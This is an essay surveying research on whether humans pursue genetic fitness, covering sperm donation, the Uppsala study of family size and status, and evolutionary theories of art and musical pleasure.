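The same essay points out that a man who wanted as many genetic descendants as possible could donate to sperm banks and have many children whom other people would feed and educate. The author calls this the winning move in the evolutionary game but has no wish to make it, even though he wants children. He wants them because he likes children and feels some vague moral obligation around them.

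Those who argue that people do pursue genetic success reply that sperm donation is recent, is regulated and has social drawbacks. Recency is the weakest of these replies. It explains why selection has not given men an urge to donate, but a man who wanted descendants above all else would not need that urge. He would only need to know about sperm banks, just as a man who wants money can invest in shares without an inborn interest in them.

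Regulation and rejection reduce the genetic benefit of donating sperm but don't eliminate it. Sperm banks reportedly accept only 1% to 10% of applicants, and customers never choose some of those accepted. If a bank accepts 5% of applicants and an accepted donor has ten children on average, an applicant can expect half a child in return for a few forms and tests. Raising two children takes decades, so by the standard of genetic success, applying achieves far more for the effort.

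The social drawbacks matter more. Donors may have to give samples regularly for months and abstain from sex before each visit. A girlfriend may dislike the idea, and if she leaves, the donor could lose more children than he gains. That risk could deter a man trying to maximise his descendants, but it is a weak deterrent for a man who has no partner or has finished having children at home. If he were trying to maximise his descendants, he would also urge his brothers to apply, because their children would carry some of his genes.

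Sperm banks pay donors, which some people take as evidence that men don't much value having genetic offspring, since men who did should be willing to pay the banks. The payments suggest this but don't prove it, because banks want the few men whose samples meet their standards, and may have to pay to attract them even if many others would donate for nothing.

A sperm donor has a genetic child whom he may never meet, while an infertile husband whose wife conceives with donated sperm has a child to raise who carries none of his genes. Sperm banks pay men to donate, whereas couples pay for the chance to raise a child conceived this way. The husband may have other reasons to agree, including his wife's wish to be pregnant. Still, many men seem to want a child to bring up, and to have little interest in a genetic descendant alone.

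The argument therefore succeeds against the claim that people try to maximise their genetic descendants, but it is poor evidence that they care little about having children. A man can want a daughter more than anything else and still have no interest in a stranger's daughter who is genetically his.

### Selection on the wish for children

Before contraception, a person with a strong sex drive and no wish for children could have a large family. Today such a person may remain childless, while someone who longs for children will probably try to have them. If differences in this longing are partly genetic, selection should now favour it much more strongly than before, and later generations should want children more.

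How fast this could happen depends on heritability, the share of a trait's variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers can estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all of the DNA that varies between people, with fraternal twins, who share about half of it. They can also measure people's DNA and test whether those who are more genetically alike have more similar numbers of children.

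*The Biodemography of Fertility*, a review of research on biology and family size, dates the interest in such methods to the late 1990s, when the sociologist Richard Udry proposed that genes, hormones and brain structure guide people's motives for having children. Researchers could look for this influence indirectly, for example through personality, which affects how much people want children. The National Academies' *Offspring* (2003) describes some progress in tracing how genes influence the motive for having children, but also a huge range of possible routes.

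For example, suppose that of ten women, two have no children, three have one, three have two, one has three and one has four. They average 1.6 children. Because larger families contribute more members to the next generation, the average child's mother has 2.5 children, 0.9 more than the average woman. If heritability is 10%, fathers contribute in the same way and nothing else changes, the next generation should average about 0.09 more children. At that rate, a rise of 0.3 would take more than three generations, or roughly a century. With a heritability of 30%, it would take little more than one generation.

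The figures are invented, and the calculation predicts only that people will have more children, which does not require a stronger wish for them. Selection would also favour a tendency to forget pills, to marry young, to stay fertile for longer or to join a religion that encourages large families. Evidence that genes influence how many children people have therefore does not by itself show that genes influence how many they want. Estimates of the genetic influence on how many children people intend to have come closer to measuring the motive, but intentions also depend on what people think they can afford.

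A common objection is that culture changes much faster than genes. In the Finnish surveys, the share of people who had ever felt baby fever was much lower in 2023 than in 2007. Selection on genes could not have caused that fall in sixteen years, which is less than a generation. Similarly, research described by Lindsey Elliott in a report from Kansas State University found that people's plans for children can change when they learn that their surroundings are less reliable than they had thought.

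Fast cultural change does not stop selection, but it makes the direction of selection harder to predict. For example, a genetic variant that makes people conform may lead to large families in a religious farming village, but to small families once the neighbours have only one child. The effects of selection can accumulate only if the same variants keep raising births for many generations.

Culture might also weaken the wish for a child. If other people's babies make people want their own, as Rotkirch and the image experiments suggest, then when births fall, fewer young adults hold a friend's baby and find that they want one. They then have smaller families themselves, so the next group of young adults has even less contact with babies. Rotkirch writes that, to her knowledge, nobody has studied how changes in exposure to babies affect people in cities, so it isn't clear how strong this effect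 is, or whether watching videos of babies on a phone makes up for any of the lost contact.

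## Status, comfort and family size

Contraception lets couples limit their families, but it does not explain why so many now stop at one or two children. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) dates the start of the fall in birth rates to about 1800 in France, 1880 to 1920 in most of the rest of Europe and North America, and 1965 to 1985 in most of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. In Europe, the typical number of children per mother fell from more than five to fewer than three, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*. From about 1970, women began to put off their first birth, and the average often fell below two.

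Living standards rose over the same period. Animals usually have more young when food is plentiful, so biologists find the fall puzzling.

Some of the fall in birth rates has not left people with fewer descendants, because fewer children die. A couple who had six babies and lost three raised as many children as a couple today who have three and lose none. But families kept shrinking after childhood deaths had become rare, and in many countries people now have too few children to replace themselves. Whether the pursuit of status and comfort now leaves people with fewer descendants depends on how many children and grandchildren people from small families go on to have.

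### Three explanations

Economists have long held that parents choose between having more children and spending more on each. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) traces this idea through both economics and biology. The evolutionary version adds that parents with few children pass on so much wealth and education that they eventually have more descendants than they would have had with a larger family.

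For this to work, an extra child must sharply reduce the number of children each sibling later has. Suppose each child from a family of *n* children has 3 − 0.75*n* children. A couple then has 2.25 grandchildren if they have one child, 3 if they have two, and 2.25 if they have three. Two children produce the most grandchildren here only because a third would halve the number of children each sibling has.

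Kaplan and colleagues argue instead that people have motives suited to conditions that no longer exist. Among foragers, nearly all wealth was food. A well-fed woman conceived sooner than a hungry one, so extra wealth led to extra births without any decision on her part. Parents had to judge only how much food and teaching each child needed. Money and land do not affect ovulation in this way. People still seek wealth and standing for themselves and their children, and they limit births when having more children would compete with those goals.

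Several conditions in modern economies act on that psychology. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) report that American men with a graduate education earned about 2.3 times as much as men with only an elementary education in 1958, and more than 3.5 times as much in 1990. Children now rarely die before their schooling pays off. They also contribute less to the household, whereas among Maya farmers the work of older children allowed parents to have more children. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder add that parents today have fewer relatives nearby to help.

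The remaining explanation is that a preference for small families can spread through culture, even if the people who hold it leave fewer descendants. A teacher with one child, for example, may influence hundreds of pupils. Stockholm University's *The demographic transition* describes mathematical models by Kolk and colleagues (2014) in which cultural evolution, unlike biological evolution, can make fertility fall, though the models don't establish that it did.

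| Explanation | Wealth and schooling of children from small families | Number of grandchildren and later descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Small families leave more descendants in the end | Higher | Highest for people with a moderate number of children |
| People seek status because it once brought descendants | Higher | Rises with the number of children |
| Norms favouring small families spread | Higher or no different | Rises with the number of children |

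Counting descendants can therefore test the claim that small families pay off biologically, but it cannot decide between old motives and new norms.

### Four generations in Uppsala

The best test is a Swedish study, *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012). The researchers followed 13,672 of the 14,192 babies born at Uppsala's university hospital between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their registered descendants up to the end of 2009. Hospital and census records gave the occupation of the head of the household and the number of children in it.

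Small families did bring advantages. After adjustment for their parents' position and other differences at birth, people from families of seven or more children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower than people from families of one or two, which puts the average person from the largest families below about 63% of those from the smallest. People from the largest families also had incomes 0.21 standard deviations lower, and fewer of them went to university. The benefits of a small family were greatest when the parents already had a high position.

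These advantages lasted for generations but faded. The size of the family the cohort members grew up in accounted for 2.0% of the variation in whether they entered university, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

The advantages did not lead to more descendants. Children in large families were more likely to die young, but those families had no such disadvantage in the next generation. People from families of seven or more had slightly higher estimated fitness (0.12 standard deviations) than people from families of one or two. Their parents had several times as many children, and each child left at least as many descendants on average.

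Goodman and colleagues needed an estimate because the cohort's great-grandchildren were still arriving in 2009. For each living descendant *i*, they took *v*ᵢ, the number of further children that someone of that age, sex and family size could expect to have, and multiplied it by *r*ᵢ, the descendant's genetic relatedness to the original cohort member. Adding these up gives

estimated fitness = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*r*ᵢ.

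If a woman's children have finished having children, and her two grandchildren can expect to have 1.5 and 1 more, her score is 0.25 × (1.5 + 1) = 0.625.

They then compared the number of children that cohort members had with the number of their grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Cohort members with more children had more of both, and higher estimated fitness, whether they came from a high or a low social position. These increases were linear across the whole range, with no peak at a moderate number of children, as there should have been if small families led to more descendants in the long run. The cohort had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than would have given them the most descendants.

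Estimated fitness rose in a straight line with the number of children, which is evidence against a biological advantage in having fewer. The correlation of 0.84 alone would prove little, since a person with six children will nearly always have more grandchildren than a person with one.

Cohort members from high and low positions had similar numbers of grandchildren, but those from high positions had fewer great-grandchildren by 2009. Much of this difference was due to timing. People from high positions had their first child at 27.2 on average, compared with 25.8 for those from low positions, and their descendants also started later. Starting earlier does not make a family line larger in the long run if its members have no more children each, and where families do not replace themselves, it may only make the line die out sooner.

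### Wealth that never becomes descendants

Jason Collins raises a difficulty for the biological explanation in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*. If spending more on each child raises fitness, the investment must eventually pay off in additional children. A family could in principle build up wealth for several generations before having many children. But the Uppsala families did not turn their advantage in education and income into larger families, and the advantage shrank with each generation. A couple who have two children instead of three immediately give up a third of their expected grandchildren, and their descendants would have to make up that loss from a shrinking advantage.

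The same evidence supports the economists' account of what parents want, but contradicts the claim that limiting family size leads to more descendants. People can have fewer children so that each will do well, and succeed in this, without gaining any descendants.

Kaplan and his colleagues had found a similar pattern in Albuquerque, New Mexico. They planned to interview 750 Anglo and Hispanic men over 50, according to the grant database Grantome. Kaplan and Lancaster report that the men most often had two children, but men with more than 12 children had the most grandchildren. Men from large families earned less than other men and had just as many children.

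Kaplan and Lancaster call the Albuquerque sample representative in their chapter on the study, while Goodman and colleagues describe it as an opportunistic sample of men at service stations. The result would be weak evidence alone, and is useful mainly because it agrees with the better study and comes from a country with a much smaller welfare state than Sweden's.

### Replies on behalf of small families

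Such data might hide a real cost of large families. Healthy couples may have both more children and healthier children, and people who love children may pass that love on to them. Kaplan and Lancaster raise this problem for studies of birth spacing, and note that in other species the animals with the most young often lose the smallest share of them. When experimenters change the number of young, animals with more young lose a larger share.

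This objection is sound, but the hidden effect would have to be very large. Suppose two siblings would have 1.8 children each, or 3.6 in total. Adding a third sibling lowers that total only if the three average fewer than 1.2 children each, a reduction of more than a third. Some unmeasured advantage of larger families would also have to cancel that reduction at every family size to leave a straight line. Researchers have also detected harmful effects of reproduction in older populations using the same kind of records. Penn and Smith (2006), in *Differential fitness costs of reproduction between the sexes*, found them among 21,684 couples who married in Utah between 1860 and 1895, and *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports a trade-off between the number of children and their success among Finns of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

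Another reply is that ninety years is too short. Perhaps a rich family gains nothing in ordinary times but survives a war or famine that ends poorer lines. No study of modern Sweden can rule this out, but it is less plausible because the advantage fades. If a catastrophe came in the tenth generation, little would remain of what the small family gained in the first. The study also covers only one cohort from one part of Sweden, and Goodman and colleagues ask for replications elsewhere.

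Critics have a better case against the broader claim that status now reduces the number of descendants people have. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* says that researchers have tended to assume from low birth rates and widespread childlessness that people in industrial societies do not maximise fitness, and for a long time did little empirical work on them. When researchers did study them, they did not always replicate Pérusse's zero result. Hopcroft (2022) used a 2014 American survey that distinguished biological children from others, and found that men with higher incomes had more biological children, even when the analysis included only fathers. In Uppsala too, people born to parents of high position had more children than people born to unskilled workers, mainly because fewer of the men were childless.

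The Institute for Family Studies' *More Money, More Babies, Part 2* reports that higher earnings go with larger families for men but smaller ones for women, and suggests that the reason is time rather than money. The effect could also run from family size to earnings, since a mother who cuts her hours to look after a third child will earn less.

Having status and working to get it can affect family size differently. A high income can help a man marry and become a father, but the years of training that lead to it can delay a family. Kaplan and Lancaster report that American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990 had an average of 2.77 children if they had not finished high school, 1.95 if they had a bachelor's degree and 1.43 if they had a graduate degree. Nearly all of the effect of education came from women marrying later and waiting longer after marriage to have children.

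These findings do not settle whether people limit their families because of old motives or new norms. In the Uppsala data, people from families of seven or more had hardly more children than people from families of one or two, so they were not simply copying their parents. They may have copied people their own age, or everyone may have faced the same new costs. Small families benefit the well-off more, which fits Kaplan's account, because those who gain most from limiting births should do so first. It also fits the cultural account if other people then imitate the well-off.

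Evidence is also mixed on whether ancestral people had the number of children that maximised fitness. Kaplan and Lancaster cite an analysis in which the !Kung of southern Africa spaced births about 48 months apart, the interval that left the most surviving children. The Ache of Paraguay spaced births further apart than was optimal.

In Kaplan's account, the motive that limits births is often a concern for children. A couple who stop at two so that both children can go to university are putting those children's prospects ahead of having a third. Care for a living child is at least as direct a motive as the wish for another. The couple leave fewer descendants, but they have not simply chosen status or comfort over family. A couple who stop at two because they like holidays are a clearer case of that choice. The birth rate alone does not show how many couples are of each kind.

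### What people want and what stops them

UNFPA (2025), the United Nations agency for reproductive health, argues that people are having fewer children than they want because of economic and social barriers, not because they reject parenthood. It worked with the polling company YouGov to survey 14,000 adults in 14 countries that hold 37% of the world's population. Respondents most often wanted two children. *State of World Population 2025* (People's Archive of Rural India, 2025) reports that 11% of adults of reproductive age expected to have fewer children than they wanted, and 7% expected more.

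UN News (2025) reports that economic barriers were the leading reason, at 39%. UNFPA also cites unequal treatment of women and fear of the future. Having children too early or by accident was also common. GMA News reports that 32% of women had had an unintended pregnancy, while 23% had wanted a child when they could not have one.

These barriers explain little of the historical fall in birth rates, though they matter to the people who face them. If everyone who missed their target missed it by one child, the average would be only 0.04 children below the number wanted, counting both shortfalls and excesses. Birth rates have fallen by three or more children per woman in many countries. Either people today want smaller families than their great-grandparents did, or their great-grandparents had more children than they wanted, or both. Without surveys from the nineteenth century, it is hard to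 tell how much each contributed.

The true shortfall is probably larger than the survey suggests, because people of 25 are predicting what will happen to them at 40. Kaplan and colleagues argue that many educated people end up with fewer children than they want because they spend years training and looking for a reliable partner while their fertility declines. A woman might postpone motherhood until she has qualified as a surgeon, and then be unable to conceive. At 28 she preferred a year of training to a baby that year, but she never preferred surgery to having children at all, so her childlessness is poor evidence of which she wanted more.

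If a man is childless because he has no partner, that reveals even less about his priorities, since he had no choice to make. Money is harder to interpret as a reason. Two couples may both tell a survey that they cannot afford a baby. One may mean that their one-room flat has nowhere to put a cot, and the other that they could not also keep the car, live near their friends and pay for music lessons. The second couple are weighing a child against comfort and status.

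Competing motives may also have lowered the number of children people say they want, because someone who answers "two" has usually already taken account of rent, work and what the neighbours would think. Status and comfort could therefore strongly influence how many children people want, even if the gap between wanted and actual family size is small.

### Did the wish for status survive the modern world?

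*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, an essay from the debate about AI alignment, argues that the desire for status still works well even if it no longer brings descendants. People recognise status in cultures with very different signs of it, such as money, military success or scientific citations. They also pursue it through careers that take decades and that no ancestor could have imagined. Contraception separated sex from reproduction, but on this view no invention has disrupted the desire for status in a similar way.

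The author later called the essay badly written and restated its point more narrowly. People work for a good reputation even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. This desire for status is a counterexample to some people's claim that evolution could only have given humans a liking for things close to the senses, such as sweetness or smooth skin, and so could never have given them an abstract goal like genetic fitness. The author does not conclude that evolution made people want fitness. Wanting status may have been more useful to an ancestor than wanting fitness, or the idea of status may have been easier to build into a brain.

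Commenters objected that people also put great effort into video games, obscure hobbies and following pop stars, which bring little status outside those pursuits. A defender replied that people seek human status in general, and that a high rank in a game is status among its players. That reply accounts for a player whom others admire, but not for someone who spends months improving a character that nobody else will ever see, or a fan whose devotion to a singer raises only the singer's status.

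A vague definition of status makes the argument too easy. If "status" covers whatever people do to impress, join or admire others, nearly every social activity counts as a success for the motive. Genetic fitness has a precise definition, so every failure to pursue it is obvious. The author had raised a version of this worry, that people may call "status" exactly those parts of ancestral status-seeking that happened to survive. The commenter who had defended the essay raised a similar objection, that people formed their idea of human status by observing what humans pursue. Humans do not pursue status in a general sense that covers every animal. For example, grooming is a sign of status in some primates, but learning this had not made the commenter seek more of it.

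Another commenter distinguished long-term planning for status from having a single, exactly specified goal behind all of one's efforts, which the essay had treated as the same thing. People clearly use their understanding of the world to plan for status over many years, but they also plan for children this way. Nobody has defined status well enough to test whether it is the single goal behind all their efforts. Yudkowsky's claim about many separate desires concerns that kind of goal, so long-term planning for status does not refute it.

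The essay still refutes the claim that evolution can only produce simple sensory tastes. How far the result extends to other goals depends on how the brain comes to want status. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the neuroscience of social motives, suggests that people find it rewarding when someone they care about feels good while thinking of them. In his account, the reward first arises face to face and then spreads to similar situations, including online ones. He says this works for certain social goals because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share a concept, but the brain has no similar way to develop a desire for genetic fitness.

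His account also suggests that people might one day feel approved of without gaining standing among other people, if they become attached to digital companions that flatter them.

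## Enjoying art and music

Art can bring status, but people also listen to recorded music alone, with no mate, child or audience present. In *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia*, Mas-Herrero, Zatorre and colleagues (2014) observe that music has no apparent biological advantage, unlike food and sex, and no practical value, unlike money. People still rank it among their greatest pleasures.

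The pleasure people take in art and music could be an evolved reward with its own function, a learned taste or a by-product of other faculties. Making art and enjoying it are separate traits, and selection could have favoured one without the other. Most research on artists' mates and children concerns making art.

### Theories of why art exists

In *How the Mind Works*, the psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that music is a by-product of other evolved abilities, comparing it to cheesecake. People like cheesecake because they evolved a taste for fat and sugar, and it supplies both in amounts their ancestors never encountered. Music may likewise stimulate faculties that evolved for following speech, telling sounds apart and hearing emotion in a voice. *Testing the art as adaptation hypothesis through artistic practice and reproductive success* (Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues,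 2025) summarises the same view of art in general, that aesthetic sensitivity is a side effect of abilities with practical uses, such as making useful objects and pursuing status. This account has the advantage of assuming only faculties that people plainly have, so its defenders don't need to show that art benefited our ancestors.

Darwin thought that music began as courtship. *Love songs and serenades*, a review of research on music and romance, reports that he compared it to birdsong and that in his theory the trait that attracts mates could be completely arbitrary. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues instead that a potential mate can learn something useful from art. *The Peacock Fallacy* sets out the reasoning for visual art. Making it takes creativity, concentration, coordination and dexterity, which depend on a person's general condition. A good carving is hard to fake, so someone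 who preferred a skilled carver tended to get a mate with good genes.

Miller's theory also explains why artistic talent varies so much. *Status and mating success amongst visual artists* (Clegg, Nettle and Miell, 2011) points out that a trait that helps everyone survive should be nearly universal and differ little between people for genetic reasons, which is not true of art. But a mating display is useful to the person choosing a mate only if some displays are better than others.

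Savage and colleagues proposed in 2021 that musicality evolved because it helped people form and keep social bonds. People who sing, drum or dance together have to attend to each other and match their timing, and they may trust each other more afterwards. If the sound became enjoyable because it drew people into such gatherings, a recording could now give someone that pleasure while they are alone.

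A rival theory treats music as a credible signal that builds on territorial advertisements and contact calls, which many animals make. A band of people who drum and sing in close time must have practised together, so their music shows rivals that they are well coordinated. A mother who sings to her baby shows that she is attending to it, because it is hard to sing while doing something demanding. The theory explains only some kinds of music this way and attributes the rest to culture.

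In *Homo Aestheticus*, Ellen Dissanayake treats art as something people do rather than as a set of finished works. People decorate, repeat and exaggerate ordinary things to mark them as special, particularly when something important is at stake, and doing this together may have helped groups stay united. The Asmat and Kamoro of Papua, whom Sorokowski and colleagues studied, are a good example. Their carvings are central to initiation rites, and they also carve canoes, tools and house posts.

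| Account | What selection favoured | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | Hearing, speech, intelligence and manual skill | Artistic ability goes with these faculties and brings no further advantage |
| Sexual display | Skill that reveals good genes, and a taste for such skill | Better artists attract more mates, or better ones |
| Social bonding | Pleasure in making music together | Shared music strengthens ties between people |
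| Credible signalling | Songs that reveal a group's coordination or a parent's attention | Listeners can judge coordination and attention from the music |
| Making special | Elaborate treatment of important things | Art gathers around rites, dangers and changes in life |

More than one account could be true. *Darwin's sexual selection hypothesis revisited* notes that the main theories that treat music as an adaptation are compatible. Sorokowski and colleagues add that a by-product can later acquire a use, just as feathers first kept animals warm and later helped them fly.

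### Painters and their partners

Sexual display is the easiest of these theories to test, because researchers can count partners and children. Experiments on attraction have given mixed results. *Evolution of Artistic and Athletic Propensities* reports that women tended to respond well to a man's friend request when his profile picture showed him holding a guitar. But *The Collector Hypothesis* cites Western research in which people did not find musicians' profiles more attractive than other people's. Neither result shows whom people would choose to have children with.

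Clegg and colleagues asked 236 heterosexual visual artists, 85 men and 151 women, about their sex lives. They recruited them mainly through advertisements in two artists' magazines. They combined several answers into one score for artistic success, including whether the artists called themselves hobby, serious or professional artists, how many hours they worked, how long they had exhibited, what prices they charged, and how much art and recognition mattered to them.

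Clegg and colleagues found that men with more artistic success reported more partners. The number of partners ranged from 0 to 250, with an average of about 11, so they used a logarithmic scale. On that scale, men whose artistic success was one standard deviation higher averaged 0.55 standard deviations higher in number of partners, after adjustment for age, income and the length of their current relationship. Women's artistic success did not predict their number of partners.

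The details support Miller less well than the main result does. The analysis for men included only 55 of the 85. Hours spent on art had the strongest correlation with the number of partners, at 0.59, followed by the artist's own view of his standing, at 0.47. Prices and time on exhibition are better evidence of what others think of the work, but neither is among the measures that correlated significantly with partners. An unconventional life that leaves time for both painting and affairs could produce the same pattern even if women didn't care about the paintings.

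Clegg and colleagues had also predicted that successful men would prefer short relationships, but found the opposite. They suggest that such men try more partners before settling on one, or have affairs during a long relationship. They could not draw any conclusions about descendants because too many participants left the questions about children blank.

### Musical ability in Swedish twins

*Did sexual selection shape human music?* (Mosing, Verweij and colleagues, 2015) used a far larger sample, of more than 10,000 Swedish twins from the general population. According to Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All*, the twins took musical aptitude tests, which measured how well they could distinguish pitches, melodies and rhythms. They also rated their musical achievement on a seven-point scale, from no involvement in music to major recognition as a professional.

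Neither aptitude nor achievement was significantly related to men's number of sexual partners. Women with higher achievement reported slightly fewer partners (a correlation of about −0.06). Men and women with higher aptitude first had sex at a later age, and people who scored higher on either measure were less inclined towards short-term relationships.

Only one result matched the display theory's prediction. Men with higher musical achievement had more children, but Sorokowski and colleagues report a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how many children the men had. The correlation might arise because men with more money or a more settled life have both more music lessons and more children.

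If music advertises good genes, some of the same genetic differences should influence both musical ability and reproduction. Mosing and colleagues also tested this in the twins. They estimated a genetic correlation of 0.41 between men's musical achievement and their number of children, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true value could easily be zero. They found clearer evidence of a genetic correlation between men's musical aptitude and their intelligence, which they estimated at 0.56. Miller could take this to mean that music advertises intelligence, while Pinker could take it to mean that musical aptitude is a side effect of intelligence.

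### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the samples could explain much of the disagreement. Clegg and colleagues compared professionals with hobbyists, all of whom thought of themselves as artists. Most people in the general population are not musicians, and very few are celebrated ones. If only the most successful artists attract extra partners, a survey of ordinary twins could easily miss the effect.

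Such a benefit might come from success rather than art. Top surgeons and footballers may attract partners too, and Clegg and colleagues concede that they cannot separate high standing from creative acclaim among artists. Adjusting for income does not solve this problem, since an admired painter can be poor. The display theory requires the quality of the work to matter, and Mosing and colleagues came closer to measuring quality by testing what people could hear.

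Reporting errors may also contribute. A man who overstates his standing as an artist may also overstate his number of lovers, which would create a correlation between the two. Mosing and colleagues' aptitude tests are less prone to this error, but they measure a good ear rather than what an audience sees or hears at a performance. The researchers also counted partners in 2005 or 2006, about seven years before they measured musical ability, so some of the younger twins had had little time to accumulate partners.

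The studies agree only about relationship length. The successful male painters tended to have longer relationships, and the musical twins were less interested in short ones. Mosing and colleagues suggest that musical skill may attract better partners rather than more of them, because it shows discipline and conscientiousness, which are signs of a good parent. Both studies are consistent with this version of the display theory, but mainly because neither measured partner quality.

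### Carvers in Papua

Contraception weakens all tests on Western artists, because men with more partners need not have more children. Sorokowski and colleagues therefore studied men in Papua who still had large families. They interviewed 231 Asmat and Kamoro men, 101 of them carvers. Carvers have high prestige there, and any man who wants to and has some basic skill can become one, so the study was not just comparing privileged families with others.

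The carvers had 4.45 children on average and the other men had 3.64, partly because the carvers were about two years older. A simple adjustment for age reduced the difference to about 0.6 children. When the researchers also accounted for the number of children levelling off after about age 40, the difference fell to about 0.5 and was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers also measured how conscientious the men were, how many uses for a stone they could think of in 30 seconds, and how quickly they could handle small pegs. After adjustment for these traits and age, carvers had about 0.2 fewer children than other men, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7 fewer to 0.4 more. Conscientious and creative men had more children whether or not they carved.

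If carvings attract women by revealing diligence and creativity, adjusting for those traits should not remove the whole effect. A diligent man who carved would still have an advantage over an equally diligent man who did not, because women could see his diligence more easily. The adjusted figures show no sign of such an advantage. In a small village, women presumably have many other ways to learn who works hard.

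The sample was too small to exclude a modest benefit, and the researchers counted all children born rather than only those who survived. They also did not judge the quality of the carvings. *The Collector Hypothesis* describes another study in Papua, by Lebuda and colleagues, in which more creative men had fewer partners and children, so even the advantage of creativity may depend on the community.

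### People who get no pleasure from music

Evidence about the brain bears on the separate question of how music becomes rewarding to a living person. According to Belfi et al. (2017), about 5% of healthy adults have never enjoyed music, a condition called musical anhedonia. Mas-Herrero and colleagues identified a group of such people who were not depressed, perceived music normally and could enjoy other things. These people rated music as giving little pleasure, and it produced none of the involuntary bodily responses, such as a change in heart rate, that accompany enjoyment in other people. They responded normally to the chance of winning money.

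Martínez-Molina, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2016), in *Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia*, scanned three groups of 15 people who differed in how rewarding they found music. They looked at the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that responds to many kinds of reward. In the group with musical anhedonia, who get little pleasure from music, this region responded less to music than in the other groups, but normally to gambling for money. One of the researchers, Josep Marco-Pallarés, told Neuroscience News that the cause is a poor connection between the reward circuit and the brain's network for hearing, not a fault in the reward circuit.

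*The pleasurable urge to move to music* notes that people with musical anhedonia can still enjoy food and sex, and reports that their urge to move to music is no weaker than other people's. An online encyclopedia article, *Musical anhedonia*, adds that they respond normally to paintings. Music and visual art may therefore produce pleasure in different ways, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

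At least one person with musical anhedonia also got little pleasure from other sounds. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes BW, whose score for musical reward was almost six standard deviations below the average of a comparison group. On a questionnaire about physical pleasures, BW's answers indicated a lack of pleasure for 91% of the items about sounds but only 22% of the others, which was close to normal. This suggests that BW lacked a general connection between hearing and reward, rather than a special mechanism for music. That fits Pinker's account, in which music uses a connection that evolved for other sounds, but one case is not enough to confirm it.

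### Music, food and sex in the brain

*Music-Evoked Emotions* reports that the nucleus accumbens, which responds to food, drink and sex, also becomes active when music gives people shivers or goose bumps. Scans with a radioactive tracer indicate that dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, also increases at these moments.

*Brain Connectivity Networks and the Aesthetic Experience of Music* describes an experiment in which Valorie Salimpoor and colleagues played listeners short clips of unfamiliar songs and let them spend money on the ones they wanted. Activity in the nucleus accumbens was the main predictor of how much a listener would pay. Because the listeners did not know the songs, they had not learned to like them by hearing them at parties or with friends, although they might have learned to like the style.

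Brain scans show which regions are active during pleasure, but not which ones cause it. Changing a region's activity and observing the effect gives better evidence. Mantione, Figee and Denys, in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, describe a patient who came to prefer Johnny Cash's songs after doctors began stimulating the nucleus accumbens with implanted electrodes. They conclude that the region contributes to the rewarding effect of music, but they call their findings preliminary and say the stimulation may have worked by altering wider brain networks.

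Food, sex and music appear to share a late stage of processing, but each reaches it by a different route. A person can lose the route for music and keep the other two. Whether all three use "the same reward system" depends on whether the term covers only the shared stage or also the routes to it.

Activity in the nucleus accumbens reveals little about whether selection favoured a love of music. Addictive drugs also act on this region, and nobody supposes that people evolved to enjoy heroin. The region responds to money too, which people have to learn to value. Any pleasure has to reach the reward system, whether through a pathway that evolved for it or one that already existed. A brain scan can therefore show that a listener finds music rewarding, but not whether that reward is primary or learned, or whether it is a by-product.

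### How far the genes overlap

*Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* (Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people who love music simply hear it better or enjoy everything more. In the study, 9,169 Swedish twins aged 37 to 64 filled in a questionnaire about the pleasure they took in music, including strong emotions, its effect on their mood, searching for new music, moving to it, and feeling close to others through it.

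The scores correlated at 0.55 between identical twins and 0.24 between fraternal twins. Bignardi and colleagues estimated from these figures that genetic differences account for 54% of the variation in how much people enjoy music. They found no lasting effect of the home the twins grew up in. If a musical home had made twins alike, fraternal twins should have been more than half as similar to each other as identical twins were.

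Many of the twins had also taken the tests of pitch, melody and rhythm, and most had answered questions about how strongly they respond to rewards in general. The researchers divided the genetic part of music enjoyment accordingly:

| Source of the genetic differences in music enjoyment | Share of the genetic part | Share of all differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| Also affect the ability to perceive music | 12% | About 6% |
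| Also affect sensitivity to rewards in general | 18% | About 10% |
| Affect neither | 70% | About 38% |

A love of music is therefore not just one sign of a general capacity for pleasure. This agrees with the research on musical anhedonia and extends it from people at the extreme to the whole range of musical enjoyment. However, the study measured general reward with a short questionnaire that did not ask in detail about food or sex, so the overlap with those pleasures could be larger or smaller than 18%. Only about 30% of the invited twins took part, and the figures may not hold outside northern Europe.

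High heritability does not show that selection favoured a trait. Differences in reading ability, for example, are partly genetic, although writing is only about five thousand years old. Bignardi and colleagues say that their results are consistent with separate selection on the perception and the enjoyment of music. The same results would arise if random genetic differences affected how well each person's hearing connects to reward, without music ever having mattered to reproduction.

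They also found that the genetic influences on musical perception overlap most with those on the social pleasures of music, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.30 or less for each of the other kinds of enjoyment. They note that this could support the social bonding hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that people with a good ear find it easier to sing and play with others, and so enjoy it more.

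### Learned, selected or neither

Learning clearly shapes which music people like, but it is less plausible as the whole reason they like music at all. Sorokowski and colleagues note that children as young as two make up songs and draw. People with musical anhedonia presumably heard music at the same weddings and parties as everyone else, but never came to enjoy it, even though they learned to value money, another secondary reward. But everyone in these studies grew up surrounded by music, so we can't tell from them how much pleasure a person would take in it without that experience.

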